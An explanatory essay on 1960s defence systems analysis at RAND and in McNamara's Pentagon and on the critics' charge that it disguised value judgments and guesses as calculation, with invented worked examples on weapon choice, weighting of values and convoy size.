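# Systems analysis and the charge that it disguised expert judgment as quantification

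## What systems analysis was and what its critics charged

Systems analysis is a method of comparing alternative forces, weapons or policies by their expected costs and effects, usually with a quantitative model. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed it after the Second World War. Robert McNamara brought it into the Pentagon after he became Secretary of Defense in 1961, and his staff applied it to questions such as whether a new aircraft carrier should run on nuclear power. During the 1960s political scientists, military officers and former analysts objected that the method disguised expert judgment as quantification. They said that analysts made value judgments and guessed at facts, then presented the result as a calculation.

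### From operations research to the Pentagon

The wartime predecessor of systems analysis was operations research, the scientific study of how to use existing equipment for a defined task. Scientists advised commanders on how to search for submarines, where to place the destroyers around a convoy and how to confuse enemy radar with chaff. According to Quade and Boucher's *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (1968), a textbook that grew out of RAND's courses for senior officers, radar and the other new weapons were so unfamiliar that officers could not plan their use from experience alone.

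Charles Hitch, who headed economics at RAND, explained what changed after the war in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (Hitch, 1955). His typical wartime problem was choosing the formation that bombers should fly on a raid deep into Germany. The type and number of aircraft, the targets, the bombs and the German defences were already fixed, which left at most sixteen cases to compare. Everyone agreed, without having to consider what the war was for, that the better formation was the one that lost fewer aircraft for the same destruction.

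RAND's first postwar studies compared weapon systems that did not yet exist (hence the name "systems analysis"), so almost everything that had been fixed became a variable. Hitch calculated that ten variables with two possible values each make more than 1,000 cases, and with four values each they make more than a million. Computers could not handle every case, and staffs could not collect the data for them, so analysts had to decide which variables to keep. They did so, Hitch wrote, "for the most part by sheer judgment". Uncertainty also grew. If an analyst's best guess about each of ten independent factors has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about half of one per cent.

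Around 1950 RAND's analysts began to take on questions of national strategy. Experienced military analysts in the Pentagon told them that strategy was an art and would remain one. Quade and Boucher thought these sceptics were only partly right. The dispute thus began a decade before McNamara became Secretary of Defense, when analysts moved from problems with known inputs and agreed aims to problems that had neither.

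When McNamara took over the Pentagon, it planned by "requirements". Each armed service used its own doctrine to work out what capabilities it needed and how many weapons that implied, and budget officials then cut the totals largely by intuition. McNamara made Hitch his comptroller, and Hitch installed the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), which used ideas first proposed by David Novick of RAND to tie the budget to analysis of objectives. PPBS combined a multi-year budget organised by objective, an information system that tracked each programme's spending and progress, and systems analyses at all levels that compared possible courses of action. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, became Assistant Secretary of Defense for Systems Analysis.

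Few of the techniques were new. Hammond (1968), in *A Functional Analysis of Defense Department Decision-Making in the McNamara Administration*, argued that their effect was revolutionary because RAND and the Pentagon had greatly refined some of them and PPBS joined them so tightly that officials could judge a decision about current operations by its effect on programmes four or five years away. In August 1965 President Johnson announced that other federal departments would get comparable systems.

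PPBS also shifted power to the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD). The Defense Department's historians in the OSD Historical Office describe McNamara as setting out to centralise decisions in OSD, with cost-effectiveness comparisons among his main criteria. *In Defense of Defense Analysis*, a War on the Rocks article by two RAND analysts who admire McNamara, credits him with astutely using PPBS to shift the balance of power away from the services. Whitehead's MIT doctoral thesis, *Uses and Limitations of Systems Analysis* (1967), observed that the strife between McNamara, Congress and the services often centred on systems analysis. Many of the method's critics had therefore lost influence to its practitioners, and many of its defenders had gained influence. That is a reason to check both sides' claims against other evidence, though it does not show that either was wrong.

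### The parts of an analysis, and where someone must judge

Hitch lists the same five elements as Quade and Boucher: an objective, alternatives, costs, a model and a criterion. To illustrate these, suppose an air force has $600 million and must choose between a strike aircraft and a ground-launched missile, neither of which has been built yet.

*The objective* is to destroy bridges and rail junctions at the start of a war. Someone had to judge that this is the war to prepare for, and that destroying bridges matters more than, say, reassuring an ally beforehand. The objective is also not a fixed starting point. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, held that there is no essential difference between means and ends. Destroying bridges is a means of stopping an army, which is itself a means to a further end.

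*The alternatives* are the aircraft and the missile. Leaving a mixed force of both off the list was also a judgment. Hitch warned analysts in 1955 to guard against an implicit "either/or", because a mixture is often the right thing to buy.

*The costs* are $20 million per aircraft and $2 million per missile, including five years of upkeep, so the budget buys 30 aircraft or 300 missiles. Both prices are forecasts. The five-year period is a choice, and a longer one would make the weapon that costs more to maintain look worse.

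*The model* connects the purchase to the objective. For the missile it is short. If each missile has an 80 per cent chance of reaching its target and a 50 per cent chance of destroying it once there, the expected number of targets destroyed is

300 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 120.

The aircraft can fly again. Let each surviving aircraft make one sortie a day for ten days, always against a fresh target. On every sortie it has a 95 per cent chance of getting through the defences, and if it gets through it has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the target. One aircraft can then expect to deliver 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰ attacks, or about 7.6, and the whole force destroys

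30 × 7.6 × 0.7 ≈ 160.

The aircraft destroy 40 more targets than the missiles. But the 5 per cent loss rate is someone's estimate, because no one has flown against the defences the enemy will have in ten years. If the rate is 15 per cent, the aircraft destroy about 96 targets, fewer than the missiles. If it stays at 5 per cent but the war lasts three days, they destroy about 57. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs like this to see how much the result changes. Here it shows that the choice of weapon depends on guesses about air defences and the length of the war.

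*The criterion* is the rule that ranks the options, in this case by the most targets destroyed for a fixed budget. It measures cost-effectiveness, which means how much of a stated objective an option achieves for a given cost. Over the ten days, the air force would expect to lose about 12 of its 30 aircraft with their crews, while the missiles would put no crews at risk. Ranking the weapons by targets per dollar gives those crews' lives no weight beyond the price of the aeroplane. To give them some weight, an analyst would need a rate of exchange between airmen and bridges, and no measurement supplies one. Hitch wrote that objectives and costs are usually incommensurate, with targets destroyed on one side and crews, aircraft and dollars on the other, and that often they "just won't add".

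Quade and Boucher use a household example to distinguish systems analysis from cost-effectiveness analysis. A man who has decided to buy a washing machine can do a cost-effectiveness analysis by comparing prices with capacities. A family that has decided to spend more on living well has a problem for systems analysis, because it must first work out whether it wants a car, a piano or a trip to Europe. Most of the work lies in finding out what the family wants.

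Suppose the general who must choose between the weapons receives only the line "aircraft 160, missiles 120." The numbers depend on every judgment described above, but he cannot see any of those judgments.

### Using judgment and disguising it

Systems analysts repeatedly said that they relied on judgment, so finding judgment in their work does not prove the critics' charge that they disguised it. Enthoven told an international conference that "value judgments are an integral part of the analysis", and that the analyst's job was to show the policymaker exactly where they entered. Fisher (1966), in *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis*, wrote that the purpose was to sharpen the decisionmaker's intuition and judgment. Quade and Boucher's list of where human judgment enters covers nearly the whole analysis: the design of the study, the alternatives, the relevant factors and the relations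 between them, the numerical values, and the interpretation of the results.

Judgment is disguised when the person who relies on a result cannot tell, from what the analysts gave him, which parts of it rest on judgment. Hoag (1956) stated the analysts' own standard in *An Introduction to Systems Analysis*, telling a visiting Air Force group that each step in a systems analysis is "made explicit wherever possible".

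A teaching example in Quade and Boucher's book shows the difference between using judgment and disguising it. M. G. Weiner of RAND compares two mixtures of army divisions and air wings. Both stop an invading force on the sixteenth day, but the one with more aircraft and fewer divisions costs $7.6 billion less. The calculation requires the number of enemy casualties per aircraft sortie. Weiner uses 25, and tells the reader that he picked the number "arbitrarily" from the range of available values. He adds that nobody should take the example too seriously. His judgment is quite crude, but he discloses it. The charge would apply if he had presented the same arithmetic without those remarks.

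### Three claims inside the charge

The complaint about disguise bundles together three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

One charge is that analysts hid value choices. In the invented case, the value choice is in the criterion, which ignores the crews. To test the charge, one would check in the studies and briefings whether the analysts named the criterion, who had chosen it, and whether they showed how the options would have ranked under a rival criterion. It also matters whether the ranking would have changed. If the aircraft had ranked first under every criterion that an interested party was prepared to defend, failing to disclose the criterion would have been bad practice but would not have affected the decision. Some critics also objected in principle, doubting that any criterion could settle a conflict between values, however openly the analyst stated it.

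Critics also charged that analysts entered guesses as data. Testing that charge requires tracing a number back to its origin, as the analysts themselves did in one case Quade and Boucher describe. They were using a study of thousands of possible bomber designs and unexpectedly found that the number of engines was a very significant factor in whether a bomber survived. They went to the designers, who had calculated the total thrust for each design but never specified the number of engines. The people who gathered the data had counted the engines on a set of diagrams. The artist who drew the diagrams had thought the shapes did not look like aircraft without engines, and had added as many as seemed to suit the wing.

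Nobody in that story meant to deceive anyone, so a guess can come to be treated as data even when the analysts are honest. The story doesn't establish how often this happened. It appears in a chapter on pitfalls, where an author naturally picks a striking case, and the analysts caught the error only because the result surprised them. They would probably have accepted an unsurprising number. Better evidence of frequency would come from audits that trace every input of a model to its source, and from the testimony of people who built the models. Sensitivity analysis then separates the guesses that decided the outcome from those that made no difference.

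The remaining claim is that the numbers gave the result borrowed authority, meaning credibility that a judgment gains from its numerical form and not from the evidence behind it. Inspecting a study cannot establish this, because the claim is about readers. Quade and Boucher warned that elaborate calculation tends to make people believe an analysis covers more of the significant factors than it does, but this was the impression of experienced insiders, and they had not measured it. They also quote members of Congress ridiculing cost-effectiveness studies, which suggests that the figures had not overawed those members. An experiment in which some people read a claim with numbers and others read the same claim without them would settle the question, as would a record of decisions detailed enough to show what persuaded the person who decided.

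Each of these claims needs its own evidence. An analyst can state the criterion on the first page and still invent the loss rate, or measure every input and fail to mention that the ranking does not account for the crews. A general can be too impressed by a study whose author disclosed every guess in it, and a senator can reject a study without ever noticing its guesses.

### Who made the charge, and who answered it

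Scholars of government and public policy, among them the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the sociologist Ida Hoos, made the charge from outside the defence establishment. Military officers made it too, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, was one of the bluntest. Some of the sharpest comment came from people who had practised or promoted the method, such as James Schlesinger of RAND, later Secretary of Defense, and Roland McKean, Hitch's co-author. Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019) reports that McKean quickly grew less optimistic about PPBS. The defenders were mostly people who had built or taught the system, including Hitch, Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith at the Pentagon, and Edward Quade at RAND.

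## The argument that calculation cannot settle conflicts of value

Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case that no calculation can settle a conflict between values. He published "The Political Economy of Efficiency" in *Public Administration Review* in December 1966 and reissued it for general readers the following summer. The later version, *PPBS* (1967), opens by recalling a time when efficiency had a fairly clear meaning: "An objective met up with a technician." The technician met the objective at the lowest cost, or achieved as much of it as the available resources allowed. Wildavsky called this "pure efficiency" and did not object to it.

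Wildavsky distinguished pure efficiency from two more ambitious kinds. Under "mixed efficiency," the analyst changes the objective to suit the resources. Under "total efficiency," he finds that he cannot get the best result with the current decision-makers, so he tries to change who decides. PPBS, which moved decisions from the armed services to the Secretary's office, fits that description. Wildavsky complained that the analysts had gone from pure to total efficiency but still spoke as technicians.

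### The steps of the argument

Laid out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. An option is efficient only relative to an objective, or to several objectives with a rate of exchange between them.
2. On most public questions people disagree about the objectives or about the rate, and politics is how they reach a decision anyway.
3. An analyst who names one best option must therefore adopt an objective or a rate that some of those people reject.
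4. So his recommendation takes a side in their dispute, however good his arithmetic is.

Efficiency is, almost by definition, relative to an objective. A missile force can be efficient at assured destruction (the damage it could still inflict after absorbing a first strike) or at limiting damage to American cities, but it cannot be efficient in general. The analysts accepted this. Hitch even reported, in his 1960 paper on objectives, that RAND had never begun a major study with satisfactory objectives, and he regarded learning about objectives as a main purpose of the work. This admission helps Wildavsky's case. If a study begins without an objective and ends with a ranking, someone, usually an analyst, supplied the objective along the way.

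The claim about politics draws on Charles Lindblom, a Yale economist and political scientist. His *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) describes "partisan mutual adjustment", in which independent decision makers pursue their own aims and coordinate by bargaining, with nobody in charge. People who bargain can agree on an action without agreeing on the reasons for it. A senator who wants to prop up farm prices and another who wants to feed poor families can vote for the same food programme, and neither has to put a value on feeding a hungry child in dollars of farm income. An analyst ranking that programme against another has to state such a value or use a figure that implies one.

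In "Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS" (1969), Wildavsky argued for separating the study of policies from the budget routine that had absorbed it. He objected to the idea that a budget system could compute the right programme, not to analysis itself.

### Two programmes and a change of weights

An invented case shows how much can depend on the rate of exchange. A government can fund one of two emergency-medicine programmes in a country with two equally populated regions. A large trauma centre in the northern capital would save 100 lives a year. A network of ambulance stations would save 84 but spread the benefit more evenly between the regions.

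| | Lives saved, north | Lives saved, south | Lives score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma centre | 80 | 20 | 100 | 25 |
| Ambulance stations | 48 | 36 | 84 | 75 |

The lives score is each programme's total as a percentage of the better total. The fairness score is the number of lives saved in the worse-served region as a percentage of the number in the better-served one. If *w* is the weight on lives, each programme's overall score is

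*w* × lives score + (1 − *w*) × fairness score.

With 80 per cent of the weight on lives, the trauma centre scores 85 and the ambulances 82.2. With 70 per cent on lives, the trauma centre scores 77.5 and the ambulances 81.3. The ranking reverses at about 76 per cent. The doctors and statisticians involved could agree on every number in the table and still have no way to tell whether 80 or 70 per cent is the correct weight.

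The government could survey the public to find out what weights people favour, but northerners and southerners would probably give different answers, and someone would have to decide how to combine them. Counting every person equally is a reasonable rule, and so is giving each region a veto over a scheme that neglects it. Whoever chose between these rules would still be making a value choice, but about how to combine the weights instead of what the weight should be.

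The weight also means nothing without the scale. Another common method gives the better programme on each measure 100 and the worse one zero. The trauma centre then scores 100 for lives and zero for fairness, and the ambulances the reverse. With 70 per cent of the weight on lives, the trauma centre wins by 70 to 30, whereas the same weight put the ambulances ahead on the earlier scale. A minister who is told only that "lives got 70 per cent" learns almost nothing, though he may feel that the analyst has been open with him. Schlesinger similarly described the measures of merit in such studies as subjective.

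Describing the trade without weights is more informative. Choosing the ambulances saves 16 more people a year in the south and 32 fewer in the north. Most people would find that harder to approve than a fairness score of 75, though some would still approve it.

### Values without a price

Ida Hoos watched analysts make choices of this kind on subjects far from defence. California had hired aerospace companies, including Lockheed and Aerojet-General, to apply systems analysis to crime, waste, transport, government information and, later, welfare. The state gave one contractor six months to work out how to cope with crime. Hoos (1967) reported on the results to a meeting of the American Astronautical Society in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems*. The society's members had good reason to hope for more such contracts.

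Her starting point was close to Wildavsky's. She argued that what the analyst takes to be the system's objective shapes everything after it, even an apparently numerical comparison of costs and benefits. She considered "whose cost becomes whose benefit" a question of interpretation that accounting could not answer. The analyst answers it when setting up the study. For instance, an engineer can calculate how many miles of freeway a city needs for its traffic, but he first has to assume how much parkland its people would give up for the road and whether they would ever travel any way other than one to a car.

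Hoos also gave a reason why a method that worked for missiles might fail for welfare. She used the sociologist Robert Boguslaw's conditions for a complete mathematical model of a real system. The model's builder must have correctly predicted the range of situations in which the system will act and the states it can be in, and must have techniques for solving the resulting equations. A rocket designer can meet these conditions, but Hoos thought the designer of a welfare system cannot, because many of the variables are hard to measure and some have not been identified. There is also no neutral test of whether a welfare system works. A radar network either detects the aircraft or misses it, but two people who agree on every fact about a welfare office can disagree about whether it is succeeding, because they disagree about what the state owes the poor.

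One of the engineers on the California crime study predicted that people would have to put a price on their values and fight to have them included in the system, or the system's designers would ignore them. If detecting crime is the only objective, an analyst has no reason to stop adding surveillance.

Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, generalised this worry in "Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?" (1972). He argued that the methods of policy analysis favour whatever can be counted, even when the analyst does not intend it. The emergency-medicine case shows how this can happen. If nobody had devised a fairness score, the comparison would have been 100 lives against 84, and the trauma centre would have won easily. Omitting fairness has the same effect on the result as giving it a weight of zero, but an explicit zero would have been visible, and somebody might have objected to it.

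Tribe also held that such methods focus on results and neglect how people reach them. Residents of a valley may accept a dam after a vote but resent the same dam if a ministry imposes it. An analyst who scores the two cases by water stored and houses flooded will find them identical. Adding a score for "resentment" would not fully answer Tribe's objection, because the residents may think they had a right to vote, however they felt about the dam afterwards.

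The mathematics does not force an analyst to leave out what he cannot count. He can put a paragraph on regional fairness next to the figures for lives and say that he has not tried to combine them. Tribe's claim therefore depends on how analysts and their readers behave. It is a prediction that the paragraph will get shorter in each draft, or that the minister will remember the figures and forget the paragraph. Both are plausible, but a philosophical argument cannot establish either.

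### The defenders' reply

The main reply is that nobody can avoid assigning weights to competing values. Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, treated defence as a problem of allocating scarce resources at three levels: the quantity the nation has, the proportion it gives to national security, and how efficiently the defence departments use that proportion. At every level, more of one thing means less of another. Anyone who divides a fixed budget acts as though a certain amount of one thing were worth a certain amount of another, whether or not he writes the rate down. A minister who picks the ambulances by instinct gives up 16 lives a year for a fairer distribution, just as he would on an analyst's advice, but an explicit criterion would at least let him see what he is giving up.

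Henry Rowen made a fuller case against Wildavsky's side of the argument. He was an assistant director of the Bureau of the Budget, which was then extending PPBS to the civilian departments, so he was defending his own work. In *Bargaining and Analysis in Government*, a paper for a 1966 meeting of political scientists, Rowen conceded that Lindblom had described how the government mostly works, but he asked whether the results were any good.

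Rowen argued that if all ends were in dispute and government only distributed benefits, any programme would be as good as any other and there would be no such thing as governing badly, which he thought absurd. Americans broadly agreed on avoiding nuclear war, reducing poverty and protecting people from crime, and some policies achieved these ends better than others. He admitted that such objectives are abstract and sometimes conflict. This concedes a good deal to Wildavsky, because an analyst needs a rate of exchange between objectives when they conflict. But Rowen gave examples where the conflict seemed small. The sugar subsidy cost about three times the sugar producers' net income, so if its purpose was to support them, the government could have paid them that entire income in cash for about a third of the money. Shipping subsidies gave owners an incentive to hire more crew than the ships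 needed. One agricultural programme paid farmers to take land out of production while another brought new land into it.

These examples matter because they need no controversial weights. If one option is at least as good as another on every objective that anyone holds, an analyst can recommend it without taking a side. Such cases are exceptions to Wildavsky's argument, and Rowen believed that bargaining produced many of them. He gave three reasons: large organisations keep doing what they have always done, as when the army kept its cavalry for decades after it stopped being useful; the agencies with the most bargaining power often lack the relevant information; and two strong parties, such as a firm and a union, can strike a bargain at the expense of everyone else.

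It is harder to tell how many cases are really of this kind. Rowen anticipated the objection that an apparently wasteful subsidy may be a deliberate transfer of income in the only form that could pass Congress. A cheque to sugar growers would be cheaper, but voters would notice it. He replied that such bargains explained some of his examples, but he believed, without offering a count, that inertia and accidents of bargaining power explained at least as many. His cleanest case was the early planning of the moon landing, when engineers compared a stage in earth orbit with a stage in lunar orbit. Both plans aimed to bring at least one American to the moon and back alive by 1970, but Rowen noted that even here some people might have preferred one plan because of the company that would build the hardware.

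Rowen's example of roads and transit bears more directly on the claim that every budget implies weights. He wrote that the country was spending ten times as much on urban roads as on urban mass transit, and that nobody had examined the balance. That ratio implies a weight, but it would be a mistake to attribute the weight to anyone. On Rowen's account, the ratio came from the power of the Bureau of Public Roads and from old habits, and perhaps no official or voter ever valued transit that way. The defenders' claim is true as arithmetic, since any division of money is consistent with some set of weights, but it doesn't follow that analysis uncovers values people already held. Often the analyst will be asking them to form a view for the first time, and how he frames the question will influence their answer.

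### Letting money supply the weights

Economists also reply that people's own willingness to pay can set the rate of exchange. A change passes their usual test, the potential Pareto improvement, if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never pay the compensation. Suppose a motorway is worth $10 million to its drivers and does $8 million of damage to the residents beside it. It passes the test with $2 million to spare. But if the drivers keep their $10 million, the residents are $8 million worse off, and an economist who calls the motorway an improvement has sided with the drivers. The figures also depend on how wealthy people are. Richer residents would probably offer more to keep the motorway away, so the same noise and dust would count as a larger loss.

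Economists have also attacked the test. Bromley (1990), in *The Ideology of Efficiency*, argued that it fails the standards of consistency and coherence within economic theory and does not match what public decision makers want from economists' advice. He attributed its survival to ideology, a view close to what Wildavsky and Tribe had said from outside the discipline.

Rowen knew that markets rarely meet the conditions under which economic theory guarantees an efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. He advised analysts to correct their figures in what seemed the right direction and to rely on political bargaining to do "rough justice" over time. This advice is sensible, but it gives the decision about who should gain and who should lose back to politicians, as Wildavsky wanted.

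### Who gets to see the weights

Critics reply that even when an analyst writes his weights down, few people read his report, and those who do are seldom the people who live with the decision. In the emergency-medicine case, the health ministry's staff would know that lives had received 80 per cent of the weight, but families in the south would hear only that a study favoured the trauma centre. The families would have had a good case for 70 per cent, but nobody would have told them that the study used a weight they could dispute.

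Hoos described several ways this happened in California. An agency that had commissioned a study owned it. If the findings suited the agency, it called the study objective and insightful, and anyone who criticised the study was also criticising the officials who had paid for it. If the findings did not suit the agency, she wrote sarcastically, it could appoint its own task force and file them as a "State Secret". Other analysts kept quiet because they might be next to face a review, and many of them moved back and forth between government and the contractors. She thought the average citizen gave in once a computer had produced the result, but she offered this last point as an observation, without measurements to support it.

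She also thought that officials valued the studies partly because they took the politics out of a decision. A proposal to merge two local authorities would normally meet strong opposition. If it was the conclusion of a systems study, its supporters could present it as a matter of logic and avoid some of the usual checks. The value choice then goes unnoticed, and the people who would have contested it lose the chance to do so.

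Rowen had a partial answer. He thought that values and facts get mixed together and that no single group can assemble all the relevant data on a complex issue. Instead of one central staff doing all the analysis, he wanted many groups with different points of view and arrangements for each to challenge the others. A southern members' committee with its own analyst would soon have found the 76 per cent threshold. But Rowen added that such arrangements work badly when left to chance and need action from a higher level. In 1966, that meant the top officials of the executive branch would decide who was equipped to argue with them.

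Congress later set up its own sources of analysis. In an essay on the spread of policy analysis, the political scientist Edward Banfield listed the new bodies: the Congressional Research Service (1970), the Office of Technology Assessment (1972), and the Congressional Budget Office and a programme-evaluation division in the General Accounting Office (both 1974). By his count, Congress employed some 28,000 professionals, a growing proportion of them trained in policy research. This weakened the rejoinder, since elected members could now have someone check the weights the executive used.

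In *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness*, Banfield warned that the political system would be in danger if analytical techniques replaced the skills of politicians. His disagreement with Hoos is deeper than it looks, because she wanted better analysis, with social scientists on every team and officials who took part in the work and stated their own objectives. On Banfield's view, a southern politician who hires an analyst to argue for 70 per cent has already accepted that the dispute is about a percentage. The politician might have done more for his region by trading his vote on the trauma centre for a hospital.

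### What follows from the argument alone

Wildavsky's reasoning is sound in many cases. When options do better on different objectives and people disagree about how much each objective matters, anyone who names a winner takes a side. His reasoning does not apply when one option is better on every count, as in the sugar subsidy case, or when a study does not name a winner. An analyst who reports that the trauma centre wins above 76 per cent and the ambulances below it, and explains what that means in northern and southern lives, leaves the choice to others. He still makes a value judgment in choosing which two measures to report, but that judgment does not determine the answer.

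Wildavsky's premises are equally true of a report that states the weight and the threshold and one that gives only the final scores, 85 and 82.2. We therefore cannot infer from them whether McNamara's analysts disclosed the side they took or concealed it.

The premises also give no reason to prefer bargaining. A legislature that votes for the trauma centre has taken the same side as the analyst, perhaps without stating any weights. Preferring the legislature requires another premise, such as that voters can remove its members but not an analyst. That is a claim about who has the right to decide, and a defender of systems analysis can fully accept it. Enthoven and his colleagues always said that they advised and the Secretary decided.

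Hoos did allege disguise. She wrote that the California teams had cloaked naive clichés in systems jargon to give an impression of precision, and that many of their recommendations were lay preconceptions that the analysis neither produced nor supported. The charge needs evidence of this kind, but her paper does not identify the reports or compare any recommendation with the calculation that failed to support it, so readers cannot check her claim from the paper. She also found the work very uneven. Sanitary engineers could handle parts of the waste problem with confidence, while other teams gave titles such as "demography specialist" to people whose knowledge of the field came at best from an undergraduate minor. The failings of those teams are little evidence against Enthoven's staff, who were working on the subject they knew best.

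## What military officers objected to, and the reply

Many officers denied that Enthoven's staff knew much about defence. Admiral George W. Anderson made this case at the National Press Club on 4 September 1963, a few weeks after stepping down as Chief of Naval Operations. He welcomed analysts' contributions to decisions, but complained that they now seemed to be "working at the wrong echelon", above the professional military instead of advising it. He added that specialists could not safely extend their judgment into fields where they lacked expert knowledge. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963) opened with this passage, then set out the Air Force's reservations.

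Anderson objected that analysts had no experience of war, so they would leave out things a commander would know to include. He also objected that analysts had once advised commanders and now overruled them. These complaints are separate, because an analyst with twenty years of combat experience could still hold too much power, and an ignorant one would do little harm if commanders were free to ignore him.

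### Experience of war

General Thomas White, Air Force Chief of Staff until 1961, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1963 that he doubted the young professors and mathematicians in Washington were worldly enough to stand up to the country's enemy. This is weak evidence about systems analysis because a remark about the analysts' character does not identify anything they got wrong.

The magazine's story about wartime convoys is more useful. Statistics showed that a convoy crossing the Atlantic lost about the same number of ships whatever its size, so larger convoys would lose a smaller percentage. But in larger convoys, ships had to wait for one another and for their cargo, the convoy moved at the speed of its slowest ship, and the ports took longer to unload it. According to the magazine, less cargo arrived in any given period.

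Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose there are 80 ships and every convoy loses four. Two convoys of 40 would arrive with 72 ships in total, and a single convoy of 80 would arrive with 76. But if a complete trip takes 20 days for the small convoys and 24 for the large one, the small convoys deliver 3.6 shiploads a day and the large one about 3.2. Someone who had worked on the docks would probably have seen the problem before the statistician did. Even so, a country that could not replace its ships might prefer the large convoy, which loses half as many on each crossing. Experience of convoys helps an analyst choose a criterion but does not settle which one is right. The magazine gave no source for the story, and its own correction, measuring cargo delivered over time, was another calculation.

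The magazine applied the same reasoning to bombers and missiles. McNamara had told Congress that strategic retaliatory forces were suited to "reasonably precise calculation". He would count the targets, calculate how many weapons were needed to destroy them, and compare ways of delivering those weapons by "combat effectiveness per dollar of outlay". The Air Force replied that a strategic campaign also needed reconnaissance to find mobile or unknown targets, which missiles could not provide. A count of listed targets destroyed leaves out an aircraft's ability to find unlisted ones.

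McNamara's phrase "reasonably precise" is also open to the objection that it did not make clear to Congress that his calculation, however precise the arithmetic, relied on forecasts. The inputs included how well each weapon would get through Soviet defences, how accurate it would be, and how much of the American force would survive a Soviet first strike. Tests could inform some of these numbers, but nobody had observed any of them in a nuclear war.

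### From advising to overruling

The armed services had long used cost-effectiveness studies privately to help decide what they wanted. Under McNamara, a service requesting a weapon had to submit studies of perhaps four or five alternatives. For each alternative, it forecast the force's size and cost in each year. For strategic weapons, it also estimated the number of targets destroyed in each of six categories and the losses to the United States, its allies and the enemy. The Joint Chiefs, the Comptroller and others commented before McNamara chose among the alternatives. The magazine reported that the services frequently had to accept a system that was not their first choice. Time's *The Whizziest Kid*, a profile of Enthoven, described his job as preparing McNamara's "shopping list" and said the services' recommendations often did not survive his independent analysis.

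The best-known case in which McNamara overruled the services was the TFX, a fighter he wanted the Air Force and Navy to share. In November 1962 he gave the contract to General Dynamics, although the services' evaluators had preferred Boeing's design. In *The TFX Decision*, the political scientist Robert Art argued that by demanding cost-effectiveness analysis, McNamara turned the expert career official into a "novice" and the inexperienced political appointee into a "professional". Acquisition Talk's *The false efficiency of systems analysis* quotes this passage as it appears in a later work by Clark Murdock.

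A Secretary of Defense normally depends on his officers because they know things he does not. If an admiral tells him that an aircraft is too heavy to land safely on a carrier, the Secretary cannot easily contradict him. But if the Secretary will consider only comparisons of cost and effect, the admiral's warning has little influence until somebody converts it into an accident rate or a cost, and McNamara's staff were better at that than the admiral's. In Art's view, only McNamara and his small staff were competent to make such comparisons, so insisting on them freed McNamara from his usual dependence on the military.

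Art's argument differs from the charge of borrowed authority because it does not depend on anyone being impressed by the numbers. Officers could think a study worthless and still lose the debate, since McNamara had ruled out the kinds of reasons they were good at giving. Art's argument does not show that the numbers were wrong. An accident rate might describe the danger of a heavy aircraft better than an admiral's warning does, or it might be a guess that sounds more respectable.

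The officers soon learned systems analysis themselves. By October 1963 the Air Force was working on figures to answer the Army's request for more Army aircraft, which had come without an adequate cost-effectiveness study. Some officers were skilled analysts. While serving in McNamara's Pentagon, Brigadier General Glenn Kent, author of the memoir *Thinking About America's Defense*, analysed the full range of programmes for limiting damage from a nuclear attack. A service with its own analysts could respond to a study with one of its own, but it still had to argue in the form McNamara had chosen.

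Enthoven replied that somebody had to overrule the services. In a 1986 interview with the broadcaster WGBH, he recalled that under the old system officers set requirements and the Comptroller managed the money, but neither weighed the requirements against their cost. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), recorded shortly before he left office, he said the Joint Chiefs had agreed on a force that would cost $110 billion. The department had asked Congress for close to $80 billion the year before, and Congress had cut even that. Somebody therefore had to refuse part of what the Chiefs wanted, with or without systems analysis.

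Enthoven also called analysis "the servant of judgment". Anderson could have agreed, but he wanted it to serve commanders' judgment, while Enthoven meant the Secretary's. They disagreed about who should decide, and no study can settle that. General Curtis LeMay, White's successor as Chief of Staff, took the complaint about authority furthest. Kirkus Reviews (1968), summarising his book of that year, reported that he contested the very idea of civilian control of the military. That objection applies whether or not the Secretary uses quantitative analysis.

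Enthoven described a way to overrule people openly. When his office and the Army disagreed about defending cities against missiles, McNamara asked him and the Secretary of the Army to go through the calculations together. They had to agree on each point or write down the disagreement, the arguments on both sides and the difference it made to the result. By Enthoven's account, most of the disputed points mattered very little compared with the Soviet reaction to an American defence, which people had hardly discussed. If the exercise went as he remembered, it met the standard of disclosure that critics said the analysts failed to meet, at least for the officials who saw it.

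### Nobody had fought a nuclear war

In his most famous answer to the complaint about inexperience, Enthoven is supposed to have told a general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had, though the story may have been embellished. He was arguing that experience is a good guide only when the future resembles the past. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so a general had no more experience of one than an economist did.

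The retort is a good reply to an officer who claims to know how a nuclear war would go, but a weaker one to an officer with relevant practical knowledge. Bomber commanders knew how quickly crews could get into the air and how often equipment failed, and a calculation about nuclear war needs both. The retort also has little bearing on carrier landings or the supply of fuel to a fleet, which officers had dealt with for decades.

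The retort also applies to the analysts, who had no data from a nuclear war either. They could still write down their assumptions and show how much their conclusions depended on each, which a commander relying on intuition might not do. Enthoven made a more modest claim in a statement the magazine quoted in 1963. He said that circumstances were forcing the Secretary and senior officers to rely increasingly on analysis rather than only on experience and judgment.

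The dispute over the B-70 bomber shows what analysis could add when officers' experience was not enough. In *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, a 1980s interview in American Heritage, Enthoven said that Air Force leaders wanted another bomber because they had spent their careers developing bombers that flew higher, faster and farther than the last. RAND's studies started instead from the objective of surviving an attack and retaliating. Bombers were concentrated on relatively few bases, where missiles could destroy them. The Air Force answered that a bomber could take off on warning and turn back if the alarm was false. Enthoven replied that it had to take off on warning because it was so vulnerable on the ground.

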